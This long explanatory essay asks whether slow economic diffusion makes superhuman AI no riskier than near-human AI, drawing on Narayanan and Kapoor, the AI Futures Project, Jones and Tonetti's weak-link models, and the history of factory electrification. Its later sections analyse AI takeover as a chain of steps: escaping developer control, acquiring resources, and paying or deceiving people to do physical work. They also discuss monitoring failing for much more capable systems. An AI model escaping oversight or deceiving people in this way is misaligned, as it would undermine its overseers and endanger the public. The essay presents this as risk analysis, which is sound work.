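# Does slow institutional adoption make superhuman AI no riskier than near-human AI?

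## The claim and its terms

New technologies usually take years or decades to change an economy, because firms must reorganise work around them, legislators must rewrite rules, and somebody must pay for the necessary equipment and training. Many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same course. Some people conclude that AI that outperforms everyone would be little more dangerous than AI that rivals a professional, since society would absorb both slowly. This argument infers the level of harm from the speed of economic change, and whether that inference holds depends on how the harm comes about.

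### Two levels of ability

*Near-human AI* does most cognitive work about as well as a skilled professional. *Superhuman AI* clearly outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers use many related terms, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the US policy research organisation RAND, lists eight of them. "High-level machine intelligence", the usual term in expert surveys, can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, so it is close to near-human AI. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is roughly where superhuman AI starts.

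Present systems fit neither definition neatly because their abilities are uneven. They outperform the best people in some mathematics but fall below ordinary professionals in other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved fast, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A single system could therefore pose the risks of superhuman AI in one field while remaining mediocre in another.

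The *risk difference* is how much more expected harm superhuman AI brings than near-human AI over the same period. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them:

risk difference = E[harm by year T, with superhuman AI] − E[harm by year T, with near-human AI]

The claim that superhuman AI is no riskier means that this number is close to zero, though both levels could still be very dangerous. Rare events can dominate the sum. Suppose, with made-up figures, that both levels cause the same everyday harms over ten years, but superhuman AI adds a 1% chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. Expected deaths rise by 100,000, even though people in a typical office or factory notice no difference.

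### From invention to diffusion

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they divide the process into four steps. *Invention* is the development of new methods that improve what AI can do, such as large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language). *Innovation* turns these methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision of one person or organisation to use a technology, as when a single lawyer decides to try a new research tool. *Diffusion* is the spread of its use through a society, including the changes in firms, norms and laws that this requires. A reviewer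 for the online law journal Jotwell illustrates invention with a new language model, innovation with a legal research tool built on it, and diffusion with law firms taking up the tool en masse.

Each step has its own speed limit, and Narayanan names several in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers herd around the same ideas. Products may be capable of a task but not reliable at it. Users worry about safety and need time to learn new tools, while organisations, laws and norms have to change before use can spread widely. Narayanan also argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption feeds back to slow the development of better products.

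A *bottleneck* is a slow or scarce step that limits the result however fast the other steps become. Kapoor and colleagues give clinical trials as a regulatory example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still pass trials that take years. Narayanan gives the electrification of factories as an organisational example, where owners had to change how they organised production before they benefited from the new motors. Other bottlenecks come from missing *complementary capital*, meaning the equipment, data, skills and reorganised work that a technology needs to be useful. Narayanan's examples include workforce training, digitised data and energy infrastructure. A hospital with paper records has to digitise them before any model, however capable, can read them.

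### From slow adoption to low risk

Set out as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. AI does harm when people deploy it, rather than when researchers develop it.
2. Institutions set the pace of deployment.
3. The limits that institutions impose lie outside the AI system, so better design cannot remove them.
4. Therefore extra capability adds little risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor supply the premises. In September 2025 they posted a guide to their essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The guide restates their thesis that benefits and risks both arise at deployment and that many of the limits on an AI system's power are external to it, so people need not worry as much about how fast capabilities develop, even if AI begins to improve itself. To show how strongly an institution can resist change, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the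 twentieth century although the drawbacks of failing to modernise are plain. This is good evidence that a large benefit does not by itself remove a bottleneck. But they also write that the limits on AI *should* be external, which mixes a forecast with a recommendation, and a recommended limit has no effect until someone puts it in place.

They do not, however, base their view of safety on slow adoption. The AI as Normal Technology guide separates the economic implications from those for safety, and says that the arguments for each barely overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set and doubt the other. Their economic argument is that more capability will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. Their safety argument is that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers and users intend. They made the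 distinction sharper in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They write there that slow diffusion explains why jobs will not vanish overnight, but that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything. Anyone who infers low risk from slow adoption is therefore using their economic argument to support a conclusion about safety, for which they give a different argument.

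The inference also overlooks the difference between deployment and diffusion, which the AI as Normal Technology guide emphasizes. A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people at once, while few of them use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The slow institutions in the argument hold back diffusion, but deployment is enough for harm, and sometimes deployment to one person is enough. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is operationally deployed and when it begins to transform society. They advise policymakers to base safety measures on what systems can do, since a dangerous capability can have consequences before wide deployment.

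A defender of the claim must also assume that harm, like productivity, grows with how widely and deeply a society uses AI. That is reasonable for some harms, such as mass unemployment, which requires mass adoption, but much less so for a cyberattack or a stolen model. Most of the dispute about risk concerns harms like these last two.

The claim grants that superhuman AI exists, however it came about, and holds that slow institutions would still blunt its effects. This goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that superhuman AI will arrive as others predict. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. In November 2025 they and their main opponents signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence)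 as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both camps agree that AI is a normal technology before that point, but that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be. In that case, according to the statement, the normal-technology view would have failed or lost its use. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this unlikely because they think building such a system takes a long feedback loop with the real world. Their confidence therefore depends on the most capable AI coming slowly, through use.

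Their position has moved somewhat since. The 2025 AI as Normal Technology guide explained that they had said little about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI carries out the research that makes AI more capable, and the improved AI continues the process. They thought external bottlenecks would stop it from leading to superintelligence, though they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. By November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani, they took the prospect seriously enough to make measuring it part of their agenda. Kapoor and colleagues still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They want a broad range of defences, including alignment, and consider resilience (a society's capacity to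 withstand harm and recover) the most neglected of these.

They also treat bottlenecks as a starting point for analysis and ask, for instance, how regulators could make drug testing faster. That is sensible policy, but every such reform removes some of the friction on which the claim relies.

### The most aggressive adopters

The fullest reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose scenario *AI 2027* depicts AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users of AI, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Much of the evidence for slow diffusion concerns tools such as sepsis-prediction software, which a hospital had to discuss in meetings, pay for, connect to its systems and train its staff to use. A chatbot needs none of this,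 and doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The reply attributes the difference to generality, because a language model fits into a workflow much as a paralegal or a junior staffer does.

The AI Futures Project thinks the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, which can use each new model in their own research immediately; governments, especially politicians and their staff; and the military. It expects some laggards, just as some government archives still resist computers, but thinks they will make little difference. It concedes that industry presents more barriers, especially where adoption means building robots and refitting factories, but doubts that these barriers are insurmountable.

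One step in the reply bears on the premise that better design cannot remove outside limits. The researchers suggest that a company with superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. A rule about drug trials, for example, is outside the AI system, but officials wrote it and can change it, and they take advice. Nobody knows how much superhuman advice would sway them. Still, the claim depends on such rules being beyond the AI's influence, and being outside the system does not ensure that.

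Narayanan and Kapoor answered the response only in part. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they attribute it to Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*. They decline to go through it point by point because, they say, it mostly argues from questions that were not decisive for them. Recursive self-improvement is decisive for Alexander but was not for them. On the speed of adoption, they repeat that the number of people who have access to AI, or have tried it, is a poor measure of how much they use it and for what.

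This is a strong answer about the economy, because national output depends on what the typical firm does and a few enthusiasts will not change it much. It does not settle the question of danger, since a few enthusiasts, or even one, may be enough to cause harm. The AI Futures Project's evidence has a similar weakness, because it shows that people took up chatbots quickly but does not show that harm follows at the same speed. The two camps disagree most directly about the risk difference when they discuss control rather than adoption. The AI Futures Project accepts that auditing and monitoring can contain AI near the human level, but expects them to fail for AI well above it. If that is right, the risk difference is large however slowly firms reorganise.

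### Delay, cap and avoidance

Much of the argument conflates brakes that work in different ways. Some only delay, as a clinical trial holds a drug back for years and then, if the drug works, lets it through. A delay lowers harm while it lasts, but the difference in risk between superhuman and near-human AI returns afterwards unless somebody has used the time to prepare. The value of a delay also depends on what arrives during it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives even odds that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that *does* half of them. He also gives even odds that it will take less than four years to get from the same starting point to AI obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the first relies partly on a rough comparison with the personal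 computer. If they are roughly right, institutions would face superhuman AI before they had finished absorbing near-human AI, and slow diffusion would have allowed less preparation than it seems to. The AI Futures Project does not rely on slow institutions to provide the time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it has proposed deliberately delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research.

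Other brakes *cap* the result, however long anyone waits. One is chance, since no amount of intelligence can predict the random part of an election. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many fields people already perform close to such a ceiling. The AI Futures Project agrees that ceilings exist but sees no reason for them to be at the human level. A cap just above the best human performance would permanently shrink the difference in risk, but a much higher one would have little effect. An essential task that AI cannot speed up may also act as a cap, which is the idea behind the economists' weak-link model.

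Some actors can avoid certain constraints that slow adoption. A drug company must run trials, for example, but someone who wants to make a poison has no reason to. Rules and procurement procedures bind only those who submit to them, so they may slow the benefits of AI a lot while barely slowing the harms. Physical requirements are harder to avoid. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026 notes that a biological attack still takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, whatever an AI system explains. The claim is most plausible for harms that depend on such requirements.

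Some of the obstacles that slow adoption can also weaken as AI improves. A firm without computer specialists adopts new software slowly, but Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that sufficiently capable AI could do the specialists' work, connect itself to the firm's systems and plan the staff's training. Regulation is harder for AI to overcome, and Alexander attributes to it almost all of the chance that diffusion takes more than ten years. He also allows that an AI takeover might depend on wide diffusion, in which case slow institutions would protect people from takeover as well as from more ordinary harms.

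The evidence comes from particular cases, ranging from electric motors in factories to AI systems that act without permission. The questions for each case are what slowed the technology's use, whether greater capability weakened that constraint, and whether the constraint applied to everyone or only to those willing to wait.

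## How a slow step limits the gain from a faster one

Economists describe bottlenecks with a model of *weak links*, essential tasks whose low output limits the output of the whole chain. Michael Kremer published an early version of the model in 1993 and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. In Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay compares the economy to a car with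 some parts that could handle 300 miles an hour but a top speed limited by the parts that can't.

The model is the most precise version of the claim about superhuman AI, because it shows when a much better machine adds almost nothing to output.

### The arithmetic of weak links

How much a weak link limits output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. At zero, inputs combine in fixed proportions, so a factory with 100 engines and 10 car bodies can make only 10 cars. At any value below one, every input is essential, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one input. At one or above, unlimited amounts of one input are enough for unlimited output.

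For an elasticity σ, economists usually write output Y as

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks and a₁, a₂ and so on are their weights. At an elasticity of 0.5 the inner exponent is −1 and the formula becomes simple. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the tasks and is A times as productive at them as people were, while the inputs to every task stay fixed. If output was 1 before, it is now

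Y = 1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

If half of a ten-hour job is done ten times as fast, that half takes 30 minutes instead of five hours. The other half still takes five hours, so the whole job takes 5.5 hours and is done about 1.82 times as fast. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when extra processors speed up only part of it.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output at A = 10 | Output at A = 1,000 | Ceiling, however large A is |
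|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 19.6 | 20 |

Let A = 10 stand for near-human AI and A = 1,000 for superhuman AI. When each does half the tasks, output is only 10% higher with the superhuman system, even though that system is a hundred times as productive as the other. This small gap is consistent with the claim. When each does 95% of the tasks, output is almost three times as high with the superhuman system. People now do only half an hour of work in the ten-hour job, while the near-human system needs 57 minutes for its part. Because the near-human AI is now the slower part of the process, improving it again raises output substantially.

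These comparisons assume that both systems do the same tasks, and their outputs are close only if that holds. If near-human AI did half the tasks and superhuman AI did 95%, output would go from 1.82 to 19.6. By definition, near-human AI does most cognitive work and superhuman AI excels at nearly all of it, so superhuman AI would probably do some additional tasks. It could also do physical work if it designed cheap, capable robots.

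Holding inputs fixed also overstates the bottleneck, because it assumes that the people AI replaces do no other work. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks and could do them equally well, each of those tasks would have 1/(1 − s) times as many workers. Weak links would still limit output, but the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4 when AI does half the tasks, and from 20 to 400 when it does 95%.

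### An estimate for the US economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary draft by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, is the most detailed attempt to measure weak links. It treats each industry as a set of essential tasks that either people or machines can do. In their model, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. They take output, wages and returns to capital from official US data, covering private business from 1950 to 2023 and five industries separately. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

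Across all the industries, machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had improved at the same rate but firms had given them no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. (Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain.) Better machines on the same tasks therefore contributed little over seven decades, and most of the growth came from using better machines on more tasks. This fits the formula, but the historical results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If firms automated at only half the estimated rate, the machines' advantage in yearly improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

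Jones and Tonetti also estimate the gain from infinitely productive software. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the gain roughly equals that share, so GDP would rise by about 2%. At 0.3, the elasticity they prefer, it would rise by less than 1%. However, this estimate covers only the tasks that software already does. A superhuman programmer would presumably also write software for tasks that people do now, which would increase s as well as A.

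In their second, broader exercise, they suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by about 19%, the figure Conversable Economist gives from the published version of Jones's essay. At 0.5 it rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity and on whether it stays the same as AI spreads.

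Both exercises keep the list of automated tasks fixed. To let it grow, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces more ideas, and more ideas lead to further automation. They run it in two ways:

- **AI continues past automation.** Machines improve as they have in private business generally. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend.
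- **AI breaks with the past.** Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks must always stay with people. Infinite income is of course an artefact of the equations, and means that growth has outrun anything the model can describe.

The drafts are still changing. In slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones showed growth of 13% by 2040 in the faster case.

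Even in the slower simulation, weak links mostly delay faster growth. If the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually climbs to 19% a year, though this takes far longer than a century. If 3% of tasks must always stay with people, weak links cap growth, which eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so if the slower simulation is right, growth statistics will not show for most of this century whether weak links delay faster growth or cap it.

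### Disputes over the elasticity and the task list

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because firms can also respond by automating more tasks. They also cite the share of income going to computers, which rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. When an input becomes vastly cheaper and its share of income falls, the elasticity is probably below one. But people have mostly worked alongside computers, and the pattern might not hold for AI that replaces workers.

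The blog Bayesian Investor disputes the relevance of the elasticity more than its value. A low elasticity holds back growth in the model because people improve slowly and some essential tasks still need them. Once machines can do every task that growth requires, the elasticity between human and machine work stops mattering. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to reach that point around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. That criticism is fair, but the forecast depends on robots, which are still far from being able to rewire an old building or care for a confused patient at night. Jones and Tonetti expect both tasks to stay with people for decades. Bayesian Investor also expects some weak links to remain after 2030,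 in energy for example, and Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create land or natural resources.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, firms would aim their research at bottlenecks, where a breakthrough pays best. Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population and who might do the tasks where people are scarce. Because the model has only one kind of idea, it also cannot represent AI research that specifically improves AI. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

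The fixed list of tasks is partly deliberate. When every task is essential, adding a new one lengthens the chain and can reduce output, so Jones and Tonetti count inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This approach works well for farming, but it accounts less well for redesigns that remove a weak link by making the task unnecessary.

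The elasticity could also turn out lower than past data suggest. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to a more optimistic estimate of AI's effect on growth, argues that a supply chain has many stages, each with its own elasticity. A stage where substitution is difficult may hardly matter at first, but it becomes important once the others speed up. An economy could therefore absorb early AI easily and run into bottlenecks later. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

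These disputes are mostly about how many tasks AI will take over, and how soon. None of the critics shows that doing a fixed half of the tasks a thousand times better rather than ten times better would transform an economy. The arithmetic still holds, but it supports the claim only if superhuman AI is limited to roughly the same tasks as near-human AI.

Human checking may be one of the last tasks to be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies verification as the weak link, with human oversight holding back growth even after AI automates 99% of the work. In the simple formula, the remaining 1% would limit output to 100 times its old level. Unlike a shortage of land, this is a limit that a firm can remove by checking less, which increases both output and risk. The temptation to do so grows as the AI gets faster, because each hour of checking then delays more output.

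### What economists expect

Forecasts also suggest how much extra capability would matter to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, members of the public and forecasters with a record of accuracy to predict US growth under different rates of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Respondents had to treat this as a description of what AI could do, and to allow for regulation, social norms and anything else that might delay its use.

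In a Forecasting Research Institute survey run between October 2025 and February 2026, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario, against 2.5% across all possibilities. According to the institute, the difference would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050. That gain is substantial, roughly what the US economy has added since 2016, but far from explosive growth. The economists were also very unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the rapid scenario. They gave the scenario itself a 14% chance.

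Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive. The economists' reasons for caution included slow diffusion, the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, and an ageing population. Some also said that war, social collapse and existential risk could hold down GDP in the rapid scenario. An economist can therefore forecast modest growth and still worry seriously about harm, and some of the forecasts are modest partly because of that worry.

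### Fewer failures in trials of the same length

In drug development, a better AI system can help even if the slow step gets no faster. A new drug usually has to pass three phases of human trials, which take most of a decade, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. If superhuman AI only designed drugs faster, it would have little advantage over near-human AI.

The quality of the drug candidates matters too. If the success rates for the three phases are 50%, 30% and 60%, round figures close to the industry's experience, only 9% of the drugs that enter trials succeed. A company then has to start trials of about 11 drugs for each one that succeeds, and it runs about 18 trials, of which about ten fail. If better design doubled the success rate in the second phase, the first serious test of whether a drug works, the company would need ten trials per successful drug,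 and fewer than five would fail. If AI could raise the success rate in every phase to 90%, the company would need fewer than four trials per successful drug.

With the same number of trials, the company would then get almost five times as many drugs through as it does today, and nearly three times as many as after the first improvement. Extra capability would keep increasing that number until every trial succeeds. The first of the better drugs would still spend years in trials. Those trials could be somewhat shorter, because a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to prove it, and a company can recruit them sooner. But no statistical method shortens the wait to find out whether a side effect appears after five years.

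### Producing and breaking

By the same formula, damage to one task can lower output by much more than a large improvement to it would raise output. In a chain of ten equally important tasks, with the elasticity still at 0.5, making one task a thousand times as productive raises output by 11%. Cutting that task to a tenth of its normal level lowers output by 47%. Sudden damage can be worse still, because people need time to find substitutes and may have none in the first few days.

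Jones himself argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can be very costly. His example is a person who uses AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In *Our AI Future*, a Stanford podcast from June 2026, he adds the electric grid as a possible target. According to the blog Future Economist's report on a lecture Jones gave in Berkeley, most of the benefits require AI in every task of a chain, but harm can follow from the first limited use.

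Attackers can also choose which link to attack, so slow tasks elsewhere in the chain don't hold them back. Danielsson (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence* that a defender must cover everything, while an attacker needs only one weak point. Suppose a system fails if any one of its ten links breaks, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each link. The chance of bringing the system down is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If a more capable AI raises the chance for each link to 20%, the chance of bringing the system down rises to 89%.

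Real systems are often sturdier than this because operators keep backups. If the attacker must break both a link and an independent backup, the chance of success falls to 2.5% for the weaker attacker and 34% for the stronger. The stronger attacker is then about 14 times as likely to succeed as the weaker one, compared with about twice as likely without backups. Links may also share a flaw, for instance when they all run the same software. An attacker then has fewer separate chances, but a single success can break every link at once.

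In this example, superhuman AI would be little more dangerous than near-human AI if near-human AI were already very likely to cause a failure. If near-human AI had an even chance of breaking each of the ten links, the system without backups would fail 99.9% of the time, and greater ability could hardly make it worse. The claim would then be literally true, but it would be no reason to worry less about superhuman AI.

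Jones concludes that, because the benefits are slow and the harms quick, society should use the years in between to prepare. US agencies value a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his slides, Jones treats spending a third of 1% of US GDP on AI safety, about $100 billion a year, as easy to justify, although he notes that the simple calculation ignores how well the spending would work.

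### When the attacker needs every link

Gaining lasting power would be harder for an AI system than carrying out sabotage. A saboteur who wants to black out a city can stop once the lights go off. To seize power and keep it, an AI would have to escape its developers' control, acquire resources, keep its hardware running and overcome any human response. Failure at any of these steps could end the attempt, so defenders might need to block only one.

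The table compares the two kinds of attack, with ten independent steps in each.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of breaking at least one link | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | almost zero |
| 20% | 89% | almost zero |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | almost certain | 11% |
| 95% | almost certain | 60% |

The last column is a good argument against expecting a takeover by near-human AI. If such a system had a 50% chance at each step, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A superhuman system with a 95% chance at each step would succeed 60% of the time, around 600 times as often. More steps therefore make a takeover less likely at both levels, but they also make the superhuman risk a much larger multiple of the near-human risk.

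The steps are probably not independent, because an AI that can hide from its developers may well be able to manage several of the other steps. An AI that fails without anyone noticing could also try again. But some step might depend so much on physical work or human cooperation that extra intelligence hardly helps. If one of the ten steps had a 1% chance of success for any system, however capable, the superhuman AI's overall chance of success would drop from 60% to 0.6%.

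Alexander suggests that a takeover might depend on wide diffusion, which would be a slow step of this kind. An AI cannot run power stations and chip factories that people still run. This protection would weaken as firms handed that work to machines, even slowly, and an AI could get around it sooner by paying or deceiving people to do the work for it.

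## Electric motors and office computers, 1880 to 2005

Electric motors began to drive factory machines in the United States in the early 1880s, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why office computers had so far done little for productivity. Many people now treat the same history as a precedent for AI. In a longer version of the essay, *Computer and Dynamo*, David advises taking a long view but also stresses that the course of such a change depends on circumstances.

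### From line shafts to separate motors

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually drove every machine. It turned long metal line shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the shafts turned all day however few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room or even the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if workers had to carry materials back and forth across the floor.

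Owners of the first electric factories replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts in place. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but little changed on the factory floor. During the 1890s some owners split the line shafts into short sections, each with its own motor and group of machines, so that they could stop one group while the rest kept running. Finally, each machine got its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive, and the shafts disappeared. Owners could now arrange the machines in the order of the work, use overhead cranes where belts had been in the way, and build lighter, single-story factories.

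Cheaper power was a minor benefit, because energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. The new layouts mattered more. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker wrote that some manufacturers had reported 20% to 30% more output from the same space, machines and workers. Even so, the older methods lasted a long time. A Maine shoe factory was still turning its line shafts with a motor in 1962.

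Devine gives these shares for American manufacturing:

| Year | Share of machine-driving power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Electric motors overtook steam in US manufacturing between 1909 and 1919, a decade when productivity hardly grew. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts total factor productivity growth at 0.2% a year in that decade and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups in the second decade, as unit drive became the usual method.

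In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) tested David's account on individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that electrified became about 9% more productive relative to those that did not. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11% more productive than mills with none, but those that combined it with steam or water power showed no clear advantage. David's account would predict this difference between full and partial electrification, but the comparison is only suggestive because well-run mills may have been more likely to electrify fully.

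Factory productivity rose by about two-thirds in the 1920s, so a gain of about 10% cannot explain the surge by itself. Damron cites estimates that electricity accounted for between a quarter and half of the growth. David and Wright also emphasise the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited the new factories. The timing of the surge therefore depended partly on events unrelated to electric motors.

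### Why factory owners waited

Few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked, and David and Wright consider this the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Suppose a new electric mill costs $1 million and its owner borrows at 10%. The new mill must save at least $100,000 a year to be worth building. If the old mill costs $600,000 a year to run, cutting that by 10% saves only $60,000, so the owner waits until the old mill wears out. Cutting it by 30% saves $180,000, so the owner builds at once. A better technology can therefore shorten this kind of delay if it lowers the owner's costs.

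People building a new mill had less reason to wait to use electricity. Damron counts 136 cotton mills that opened in North Carolina after 1919, and 117 of them used it. Some of the others had taken over an old factory or were in towns with no other electric mill.

A factory also needed a supply of electricity. Damron found that factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify. According to Devine, utilities powered 36% of the motor capacity in factories in 1909 and 57% by 1919. Electricity became cheaper, which David and Wright attribute partly to large power stations and partly to politics, as utilities escaped regulation by town governments and could attract investment more easily. Electrifying also took capital, which is mostly why corporations were much more likely to do it than partnerships or single owners.

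### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this a *productivity paradox*, a period in which a technology is in wide use but measured productivity does not rise. Output per hour in US private business grew by about 1.5% a year in the 1980s and early 1990s. From 1995 to 1998 it grew a percentage point faster, and the faster growth lasted until about 2004. Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration.

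Studies of individual firms help explain the delay. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as would be expected from their cost. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much, which suggests that firms needed time to change how they worked. In a 2002 study with Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers raised productivity more in firms that had also reorganised work, for example by giving teams more control over decisions.

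*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) cites an estimate that each dollar a company had spent on computers was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value. Nobody would pay that much for the machines alone, so investors were presumably also valuing the software, training and new procedures that came with them.

### Productivity that falls before it rises

Brynjolfsson and colleagues modeled how these hidden assets affect measured productivity. A firm that adopts a major new technology first spends money and working time on things that statisticians do not count as output, such as new procedures and staff skills. Its measured productivity falls because it produces less for sale with the same resources. Later the firm uses those assets to produce more, and its measured productivity rises above the true figure because the statistics do not count those assets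 as inputs. The researchers call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, after its shape on a graph.

Suppose a company has 100 workers, who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to build an online ordering system and teach customers to use it. The system then adds $300,000 a year to output for ten years. At an interest rate of 8%, that roughly repays the $2 million in lost output.

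| Period | Goods produced per year | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9.0 million | $90,000 |
| Years 3 to 12 | $10.3 million | $103,000 |

In the first two years the workers produce as much as before, but a tenth of their output is an ordering system they are building. From the third year they produce more because they have the system to work with. A statistician who counts only the goods sees productivity fall by 10% and then jump by 14%.

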